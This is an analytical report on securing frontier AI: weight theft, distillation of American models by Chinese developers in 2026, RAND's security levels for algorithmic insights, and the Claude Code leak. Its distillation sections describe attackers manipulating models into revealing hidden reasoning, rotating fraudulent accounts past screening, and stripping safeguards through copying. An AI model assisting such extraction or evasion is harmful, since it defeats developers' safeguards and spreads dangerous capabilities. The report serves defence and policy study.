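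These enclaves would greatly restrict developers. Each has to fit in one building, and anything too large for the slow connection has to leave on an encrypted disk under guard. Developers increasingly want to train a single model across several distant data centres, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might become infeasible. They speculate that updates could instead be carried between sites once a day. Current chips also don't provide enough protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their memory protection, and the commercial designs aren't meant to resist an attacker who can physically open the machine.

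The draft also sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those nearest the weights. It requires two people to approve critical operations and would keep phones and other wireless devices outside. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that companies could not simply copy government practice because clearances take too long, many key engineers are not American citizens, and extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. The strictest measures may therefore cause a larger slowdown than the 10 per cent in Aschenbrenner's example, though nobody has measured the effect at a working AI company.

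Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which shows that the companies take the problem seriously but does not commit them to building anything. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. *After Mythos*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends smaller steps first, including a pilot to measure the cost of running a model under advanced security. It also recommends that the National Security Agency (NSA) help AI developers and data centres detect threats, on a voluntary basis.

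### The public record of leaks and thefts

Two well-known leaks of model weights involved people who already had permission to use them. In early 2023 Meta planned to release LLaMA, a language model, to researchers and partners in stages. Within about a week of the announcement, the weights were on the message board 4chan, and outside developers were soon building on them. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. According to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, Mistral had reportedly shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it.

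Neither company could get its file back. RAND counted at least one of the two cases as a leak of one of the most capable models of its time. The cases show that sharing weights with partners can defeat a company's own good security, but they provide little evidence about whether a spy could reach weights that a company never shares. Volkov and colleagues suggest letting outside auditors examine models in secure rooms, where they could study the weights without taking data away. Letting auditors only send questions to the model would protect the weights better, but would prevent some of the most useful safety tests.

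By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The main allegation came from unnamed insiders cited by Harris and Harris, who claimed that states were stealing weights regularly. Other kinds of breach have been confirmed or reported. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. Using a model gives an intruder much less than having its weights would, because the company still controls every copy and can cut off the user.

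American officials have spoken more openly about other channels. In testimony in April 2026, Lohn described Chinese recruitment of researchers, smuggling of chips and copying of model outputs, but gave no example of stolen weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models.

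The lack of a confirmed case is decent evidence against theft by leakers who want attention or criminals who want buyers, because both have reason to show off the file, as happened with LLaMA. It is much weaker evidence against theft by intelligence agencies, which gain by keeping quiet. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

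China's reliance on distillation also hints that its companies don't have the weights of the best American models. If they did, they would have less reason to collect millions of answers from those models. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for its own work rather than give it to a company, partly because a sudden improvement in a commercial product could reveal the theft. The public evidence is therefore consistent with no such thefts, or with a few in which the thieves kept the models to themselves.

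Lohn thinks China had limited reason to steal AI models until recently, because they offered little tactical advantage. Mythos changed that, and China could not pay to test it because Anthropic restricted access. Withholding a model from the public closes the distillation channel but makes the weights more attractive to steal.

### What a thief would gain

A thief avoids the cost of training, which was about $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to figures RAND cites. Generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. These figures are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of using it explains why the weights are worth stealing.

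The thief also escapes the owner's supervision, because a company can block a customer who asks for help with an attack but can't control a model on someone else's computers. Fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, could stop the model from refusing dangerous requests or adapt it to military work. The file can reveal methods such as the architecture, which Nevo and colleagues think a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The training recipe is harder to recover, because the weights don't record which data the developer chose or which experiments failed.

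Running the model still takes chips. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power and otherwise similar equipment can run about a tenth as many copies at the same speed. That would hurt a company trying to serve hundreds of millions of people, but it would matter much less to an intelligence agency searching a few important programs for flaws.

Stolen weights also lose value quickly. IAPS estimates that China is seven to eight months behind the American frontier, slightly more than Lohn's half-year, so stealing a model the day it was finished would gain only about that much time, and stealing it later would gain less. To keep up with the frontier, the thief would have to steal each new model soon after training, and each attempt risks discovery. Security that delays a thief by half a year can therefore close most of this channel, even if it eventually fails.

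### If the stolen model can do AI research

That calculation assumes that a stolen model only does ordinary work. A model that can do AI research could help the thief design its successor, and the thief would then keep benefiting after the stolen model was out of date.

This is the main case that Thiergart and colleagues had in mind when they wrote the draft standard. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Amodei's statement that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. A group of forecasters published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, alongside a separate *Security Forecast* by Romeo Dean. In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's model early in 2027, when the model is already speeding up research. The theft narrows the American lead but does not end it, because China has fewer chips. The scenario is a detailed guess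 and doesn't establish how likely a theft is, but it shows why the effect of a theft depends on compute.

Suppose two countries have the same number of chips, and one is seven months ahead with a model that does most of its AI research. If the other country steals the model, the lead largely disappears. It may not come back, because both sides now have the same automated researchers and can run the same number of experiments. If the thief has a tenth as many chips, it catches up on the day of the theft and then starts to fall behind again. How fast it falls behind depends on how much AI research is limited by experiments, which need chips, and how much by good ideas, which a few copies of a strong model might supply.

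Such a model would be easier to protect in one respect, because a company with no customers waiting for answers could accept a very slow connection to the outside. Thiergart and colleagues expect that a company close to automating its research will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The company would still give up revenue in the meantime and have to resist pressure from investors and users to release the model.

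Timing may be a greater obstacle. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, so the first model worth this much protection could arrive before any building is ready to hold it. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work was probably about three years late. She still thought that an intense effort could succeed and that even partial success would make theft much more expensive.

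## Copying a model through its public service

A developer that guards its weights perfectly still sends the model's answers to anyone who pays for them. A rival can train its own model on those answers and gain much of a capability without breaking into the developer's systems.

### How distillation works

A distiller starts with its own model, the student, and many tasks, such as programming problems or questions about a contract. It sends the tasks as prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It discards the poor replies and trains the student to predict each remaining one from its prompt, piece by piece, much as in pretraining. With enough examples, the student begins to answer new prompts roughly as the teacher would.

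The reasoning that leads to an answer is often more useful to the student than the answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the written steps, which developers call the chain of thought, show how to reach it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide the full reasoning from customers, and much of the copying they reported in 2026 was an attempt to recover it. A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training reinforces what it did in its better attempts. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had used Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme.

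A distiller can train a student to copy the teacher's behaviour from its replies, without having the teacher's weights or training recipe. The student can have a different architecture and different weights. But the distiller needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it on. Distillation also doesn't reveal how to build the teacher, so the distiller has to collect new replies when a better teacher comes out.

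In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next fragment of text. Customers normally see only the teacher's output text, which contains much less information. Epoch AI therefore considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for what rivals do. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American companies object to rivals who distil their models secretly and against the terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

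### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In a memo of 12 February 2026, which TechInformed quotes, it told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American labs. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave much larger counts for some of them.

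| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
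| SenseTime | None | No count |

Anthropic had already reported part of Alibaba's campaign in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology policy group SCSP, gives the earlier figure as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

The number of exchanges a company has with a model can also differ from the number of training examples it gets. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, according to Anthropic, and presented Claude's replies as those of its own Kimi model. It saved at least some of the replies for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research on model design. But SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which would not appear in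 a count of its own requests.

The US government made similar accusations. ASIS International reported on a White House memo in April that described coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of accounts. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a cybersecurity advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) had copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

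OpenAI accused Moonshot by name on 30 September. Its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, described an effort, starting in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI said the operators had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, counted 16,000 requests through 4,000 accounts, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's counts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that two months before the accusation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early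 to tell whether Moonshot had distilled its models.

Beijing replied to the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the charges groundless. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions in June, and *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic added to its own list three months later. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to stop others from advancing the way it had.

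These counts come from companies that compete with the developers they accuse, and no outsider has verified them. But the accusations are fairly specific. Anthropic said that details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen the same operators on their own services. It also said it watched MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation as normal practice, which is weaker than denying that the companies collected the answers. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale copying took place, but the exact counts and some of the attributions are less certain.

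### Is distillation the "core" of Chinese AI development?

The three agencies made a stronger claim than Anthropic, which had said in February that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The agencies said distillation was the core of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

The agencies inferred their claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither shows how much the campaigns improved the models. A company might collect a hundred million answers and still make most of its progress through its own experiments, and a few million answers might help a lot if they were well chosen. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

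Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and the first R1, the reasoning model that alarmed Washington, in January 2025. Most of the listed models came out too late to have helped train either one. Claude 3.7, for example, came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and are old enough to have contributed to the first R1. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, and the agencies may have meant the newer versions.

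The agencies also say Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later on the Commerce Department's order, and brought it back at the beginning of July. Kimi K3 was out by 23 July, so Moonshot could have queried Fable 5 for less than four weeks. That is enough time to collect many answers for post-training, but hardly enough to base a new model on them. Anthropic says the vast majority of the relayed requests from Moonshot's customers went to its Opus models, which rank below Fable. It describes only one attempt to copy Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have had other evidence, but they did not publish it.

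The timing of China's progress doesn't fit the claim very well either. In the index of model capabilities that SCSP reproduces, Chinese developers caught up most between September 2023 and January 2025, largely before the campaigns in the advisory, and then fell back somewhat by November 2025. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and SCSP says such scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

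ByteDance, a large Chinese developer, seems to have chosen not to copy its rivals. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reported that its founder, Zhang Yiming, had forbidden the practice and accepted slower progress. ByteDance is not among the agencies' six companies or Anthropic's seven. If the report is right, a Chinese developer could do without distillation, but its founder thought that doing so had a real drawback.

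The evidence supports a narrower claim than the agencies make, which is that several Chinese developers regularly use American models' answers in post-training and save time and money by doing so. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence of distillation and some who praised Kimi K3's technical innovations. A developer can do original engineering and still copy, however. Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone, and the agencies say DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent to obtain data by distillation.

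### How much compute a copy saves

Some of the best public evidence on the size of the effect comes from R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples totaled about 4 billion tokens, a small amount for AI training. Epoch AI compares the results on three tests: AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The sizes in the table are active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token.

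| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

In Epoch AI's interpretation, distillation let the students reach their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than they would otherwise have needed, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. Epoch AI finds such a large difference suspicious because it suggests that the reduction in compute depends heavily on the choice of test. A student can become very good at the kind of problem in its training examples without becoming equally good at everything else.

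Broader comparisons suggest a smaller benefit. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed to that result, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as the upper limit for this case. In another example, people comparing answers preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the smaller model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. Epoch AI guesses from this mixed evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but it calls the evidence weak.

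Distillation also has limits that more data may not remove. Small students lose a lot of their teacher's ability, as the bottom row of the table shows, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. OpenAI's small models often do worse on questions that require recalling many facts. Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a distiller still has to build training environments and pay for the chips to run them.

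The reported campaigns were large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen students. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it gives no figures. It also found that a student could acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with both. The teacher's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants Congress to act against distillation, but the finding is plausible. It implies that blocking questions on a few dangerous topics isn't enough to make a strong general reasoner safe to sell.

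### What screening can achieve

A company that wants to keep selling its model can try to identify distillers among its customers. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, checks some customers' identities, blocks suspicious requests and shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to share information with each other and to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers. Each measure can affect honest customers. Identity checks put some people off, hidden reasoning makes an answer harder to check, and a wrongly suspected customer might get worse answers without knowing it.

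Screening has had some success. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Anthropic's safeguards made the attempt so unproductive that Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to another American lab's best model and to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, because they thought both had weaker safeguards. Good defences at one company may therefore just send distillers to a competitor.

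Distillers also benefit from persistence. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. A different lab tried more than 12,000 requests to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

Even a filter that stopped 99 per cent of copying requests would be unlikely to close this channel. If Anthropic had stopped that share of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would still have got through, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its Qwen students. The filter would still do some good, because copying a broad frontier model probably takes more and better examples than that. Companies can also buy transcripts from intermediaries whose customers don't know that anyone is saving their conversations,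 and the model's developer may see nothing unusual in those requests.

### Withholding the model

The only sure way to stop rivals from collecting a model's answers is to keep the model from the public. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 and has done the same with the later Mythos 5. By September it had seen no attempts to distil either model, although seven Chinese developers had tried to distil the models it sold openly. A small group of known customers is much easier to watch, and an organisation that suddenly sent millions of requests would stand out. Outsiders did reach Mythos Preview through a contractor, so restricted access isn't a perfect barrier, but distillation needs more answers than brief access would provide.

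Mythos's abilities did not stay scarce for long after it was withheld from the public. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported at the end of September that Anthropic itself had warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. That was less than six months after Mythos's restricted release. Zhipu had also been distilling another American company's best model for the same skills, though how much this contributed to GLM-5.3 is unknown. A company that withholds its model gains little if a competitor sells one almost as good, so closing the channel would require every leading developer to withhold comparable models at the same time.

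The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was a harsher test. Nobody could copy Fable while it was unavailable, but the order could not recall any answers that distillers had collected in Fable's first three days. It also left Anthropic's other models on sale, including the Opus models that were the main targets. Alibaba's and Moonshot's campaigns against Claude ran from May to July, which includes the whole withdrawal. An order covering every model worth copying would have closed far more of this route, but it would also have shut down most of Anthropic's business.

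That loss matters for the technological lead as well as for shareholders, because sales help pay for chips. If a leader has ten times its rival's compute, and distillation makes the rival's compute go three times as far, in line with Epoch AI's guess, the leader's effective advantage falls from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. Withholding the model would restore the full advantage if the leader could still afford all its chips. But if the lost income forced it to cut its compute by two-thirds, its advantage would again be about 3.3-fold, and it would have no customers. If the loss forced a smaller cut, the leader would have a larger advantage than it had while selling access. A government could replace the lost income with public money, or the company might earn enough by using the model itself, but neither would help the people and businesses that wanted to use the model.

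Withholding a model also reduces what outsiders can learn about it. Independent researchers can test only the models they can access, and a few dozen partners will try fewer unusual uses than millions of customers. The developer also loses some information about its rivals. Because DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic saw material from Chinese police software projects, a Russian defence agency and a user it thought was probably linked to the Chinese army. It would have seen none of this if it had sold nothing to the public.

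Delaying a model's public release would cost less than permanently banning it. A company could use its newest model internally and with vetted partners for six months while selling the previous one, so that distillers would always be copying an older model. It would lose some sales during those months, and customers might leave for a competitor that released its best model immediately. No company can prevent that alone, but a law could impose the same delay on every American developer. The law would not bind foreign developers, and the delay would do less to hold back distillers once foreign models were good enough to copy.

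## Leaks of algorithmic insights

A leaked training method can improve every model a rival builds afterwards, unlike distillation, which copies one finished model. In a July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what a company would have to do to protect such methods. They started from RAND's five security levels for model weights and adapted them to know-how.

### What counts as an insight

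The RAND team divides algorithmic insights into three classes. Training insights include new architectures, better training algorithms, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more compute and data. Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback and forms of fine-tuning that save compute by adjusting only a small share of the weights. Deployment insights make a finished model faster, more capable or cheaper to run. One example is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and limits what it can do.

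RAND's definition excludes weights, raw data and ideas that are already public. But it includes a company's own version of a public idea, and many valuable secrets are probably of this kind. For example, every developer knows that reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning, but some don't know which settings keep a very large training run from failing.

A rival needs a large cluster of chips to benefit much from most training insights, but a small group can apply many post-training and deployment methods to an open-weight model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that the post-training and deployment methods may need particular attention if they make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. A company that guarded only the methods most useful to China might fail to protect those most useful to a terrorist group.

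### Three secrets compared

How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Its value to a thief depends on its transferability, which is how well it works in other systems, and its shelf life, which is how long it takes for something better to replace it or for someone else to find it. Three kinds of secret differ greatly in these properties.

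| Property | Attention mechanism | Full training pipeline | Training trick with no visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One line of mathematics | Tens of thousands of lines of code | Perhaps a few sentences |
| People who need it | Most people who work on the model's code | Many engineers, often for one part each | Possibly a handful |
| Where it exists | Code, documents, memories | Mostly code and documents | A settings file, notes, memories |
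| Visibility from outside | Partial | Low | None |
| Transferability | Very high | Low without the owner's machines and data | Varies |
| Shelf life | Many years | Short, as engineers keep changing it | Until rivals find it themselves |

Workshop participants told RAND that an insight like the attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Attention is the central part of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and an engineer could explain it in a few minutes. It lets a model weigh how much each piece of a text matters to each other piece, using the formula softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. For every piece, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, which are collected in Q, K and V. It multiplies each query by every key to score how relevant one piece is to another, then divides the scores by the square root of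 d, the length of a key, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the model uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values.

A whole training pipeline is too long to memorise and repeat in conversation, but its code is small enough to send quickly over a computer network. If outgoing data were limited to ten kilobytes a second, a terabyte of weights would take three years to steal, but 50,000 lines of code would take minutes. The pipeline's complexity is more of an obstacle after the theft, because the thief has to make it work with different chips and data.

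A training trick that leaves no trace in the model's behaviour is the best candidate for a lasting secret, provided few people know it. Competitors can't work it out from the product and may not know there is anything to look for. But the owner can't detect it in a competitor's product either, so a leak could go unnoticed for years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, though they relied on examples such as attention and did not measure value or security across a sample of insights. Insights still differ in an important way from weights, where the most valuable asset is easier to defend because it is an enormous file.

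### What the experts feared most

The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, half of them in person and half in writing, and the team interviewed eight experts separately. Participants judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each method of attack, and whether defences could counter it. They answered yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the attack and defence scores to see where a draft security level was too weak or stricter than necessary.

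The final list has 44 methods of attack. RAND's earlier study of weights supplied 38, and six are new:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks what it has seen

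All but the last of these work because a person can hear, read or repeat an insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which friendly hackers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and 49 per cent of attempts took less than 15 minutes.

Workshop participants consistently ranked human sources as the top threat. Spies can blackmail or seduce an employee, but they can also ask good questions at a conference, where AI researchers expect to discuss their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. The participants thought even amateurs could use some methods, such as finding exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because those depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

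A high feasibility score means experts think an attack could work. It doesn't show how often anyone has tried it against an AI company, or how much a rival gained. The participants also scored methods separately, but a real operation would combine several. Three participants specialized in human intelligence and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was better placed to judge how a spy might get a researcher talking than what a competitor could build from the conversation. The report doesn't include a table of the scores, so readers can't see how far human sources ranked above other threats or how much the experts disagreed.

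### From need-to-know to living on site

Each level for insights aims to stop the same attackers as the same-numbered level for weights. It includes everything in the lower levels and the matching protection for weights.

| Level | Main additions for insights |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nondisclosure agreements that cover insights; software that watches devices and networks for intruders |
| 2 | Sharing only with teams that need the information; encrypted devices; security training; formal exit procedures |
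| 3 | Codenamed compartments with their own access lists and nondisclosure agreements; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour; spot checks |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people to open the most sensitive material; isolated networks; limits on foreign travel; disclosure of personal relationships that could create a risk; searches at the exit |
| 5 | Cleared staff confined to one top compartment; no remote work; tighter travel limits; possibly living quarters on site |

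Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers already meet levels 1 and 2, and they compare level 3 to ordinary practice among defence contractors. They expect levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works. A level 5 company might have to exclude foreign nationals from its most sensitive research.

Compartments are the main defence from level 2 upwards. To illustrate this, the RAND team imagined a company whose training team has a recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr. Chen, who selects training data for another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data. If the company has no safeguards, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, she opens it in an internal repository that any employee, or a thief with one employee's password, could also open.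 At level 2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary of how data affects the results but not the recipe.

At level 3 the two teams are in compartments called ALPINE and SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes the summary, and software records the transfer and raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. Level 4 requires two people to approve the request and puts a hidden mark in Dr. Chen's copy so that investigators could trace a leak to her. At level 5 she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Administrators who can't see technical material pass on her request, two researchers write an answer, a security officer checks it, and two people hand over the file on a portable drive. A spy on her team would get only the summary, and the spy's agency would need a separate operation against ALPINE to get the recipe.

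### What compartments cost researchers

RAND gives no estimate of how much this slows research. The experts agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed strongly about whether the protection from stricter measures was worth the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, because a company can lock up a file of weights without stopping its researchers from talking to one another.

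Dr. Chen's request takes time because whoever writes the summary has to guess which details she needs. If the summary raises another question, she has to send a second request through the same process. She at least knew what to ask, whereas a researcher in a company with strict compartments might never learn that another team has already solved part of her problem. Workshop participants also regarded knowledge of what does not work as part of an insight. If that knowledge stays inside a compartment too, another team may spend weeks of computing time repeating a failed experiment.

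AI tools make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may show employees material from compartments they aren't allowed to enter. At level 4, researchers who work on sensitive insights can't use assistants run by outside companies. A frontier developer could use its own model, but each compartment would need an assistant that can read only that compartment's files.

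Lohn also warns that companies are making their working knowledge easier to steal by writing more of it down for AI agents to use. In the past, someone who stole a blueprint often lacked the experience to make the design work, because it was in the engineers' heads. Once that experience is written down, a hacker can steal it along with the blueprint. Agents might also reduce the number of people who need to know a secret, which would partly offset the risk.

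### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, the harness that lets its models edit files, run commands and write software. Companies normally distribute such programs in a compressed form that people can barely read. According to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*, the new version included a 59.8-megabyte source map, a file that engineers use to recover the original code. An intern at a blockchain company noticed the file and posted the recovered code online. VentureBeat reported that thousands of developers were examining about 512,000 lines of code within hours. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

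Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, quoted Anthropic's explanation that the leak was "human error, not a security breach". The company had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. The code is just as useful to a competitor either way. A badly configured release is also the sort of failure that RAND's experts thought an amateur could exploit.

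The leak showed competitors how a product with $2.5 billion in annualised revenue, by VentureBeat's figure, manages its tools and memory, though it did not include model weights. They could also see unfinished features, such as an agent called Kairos that appeared to keep working in the background, and signs of an unreleased model. Lohn pointed out that the code contained a routine for poisoning the data of anyone who tried to copy the product, and he assumed that Chinese developers had noticed it. Such a routine is much less useful once its targets know where it is.

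Competitors imitated Claude Code in the months after the leak, though not necessarily because of it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examined the code of eleven coding agents, including a circulated copy of Claude Code, and compared eight of them with versions from three months earlier. OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks, the points at which users can insert their own commands, and could import Claude Code's settings. OpenHands could read Claude Code's plugins. But customers need to know the hook names and plugin format to use these features, so competitors could have copied both from the public product.

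Developers also had plenty of similar code to learn from. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's openly available Gemini CLI. Barbaste and colleagues also describe an agent of about 100 lines whose reported scores on a standard software-repair test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the developers tested their agents with different models and at different times, but it suggests that much of a large harness is there for safety, error recovery and cost control, and that a competitor with a weaker model would not catch up by copying the code.

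The leak is weak evidence about how often training methods leak. Anthropic has to send customers some version of the harness because it runs on their computers, but it never has to share a training recipe outside the company.

### Testing the 90 per cent argument

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compared doing research at 90 per cent of its current speed with having rivals instantly steal everything. If those were the only choices, secrecy would be better even if it slowed research by 50 per cent. But rivals also do their own research, and leaks may be partial or slow.

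Suppose the leader's research produces 100 units of progress a year, and a rival produces 60 without any leaks. The leader's advantage grows by 40 units a year. If secrecy slows the leader by 10 per cent, its advantage grows by only 30 units, a quarter less, because the rival has not slowed down. The table shows how much of the original 40 units would have to leak without secrecy to offset different slowdowns. It makes the generous assumption that secrecy stops every leak.

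| Slowdown from secrecy | Yearly gain with secrecy | Secrecy pays if the share that would otherwise leak is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 units | Over 25% |
| 20% | 20 units | Over 50% |
| 30% | 10 units | Over 75% |
| 40% | None | Never large enough |

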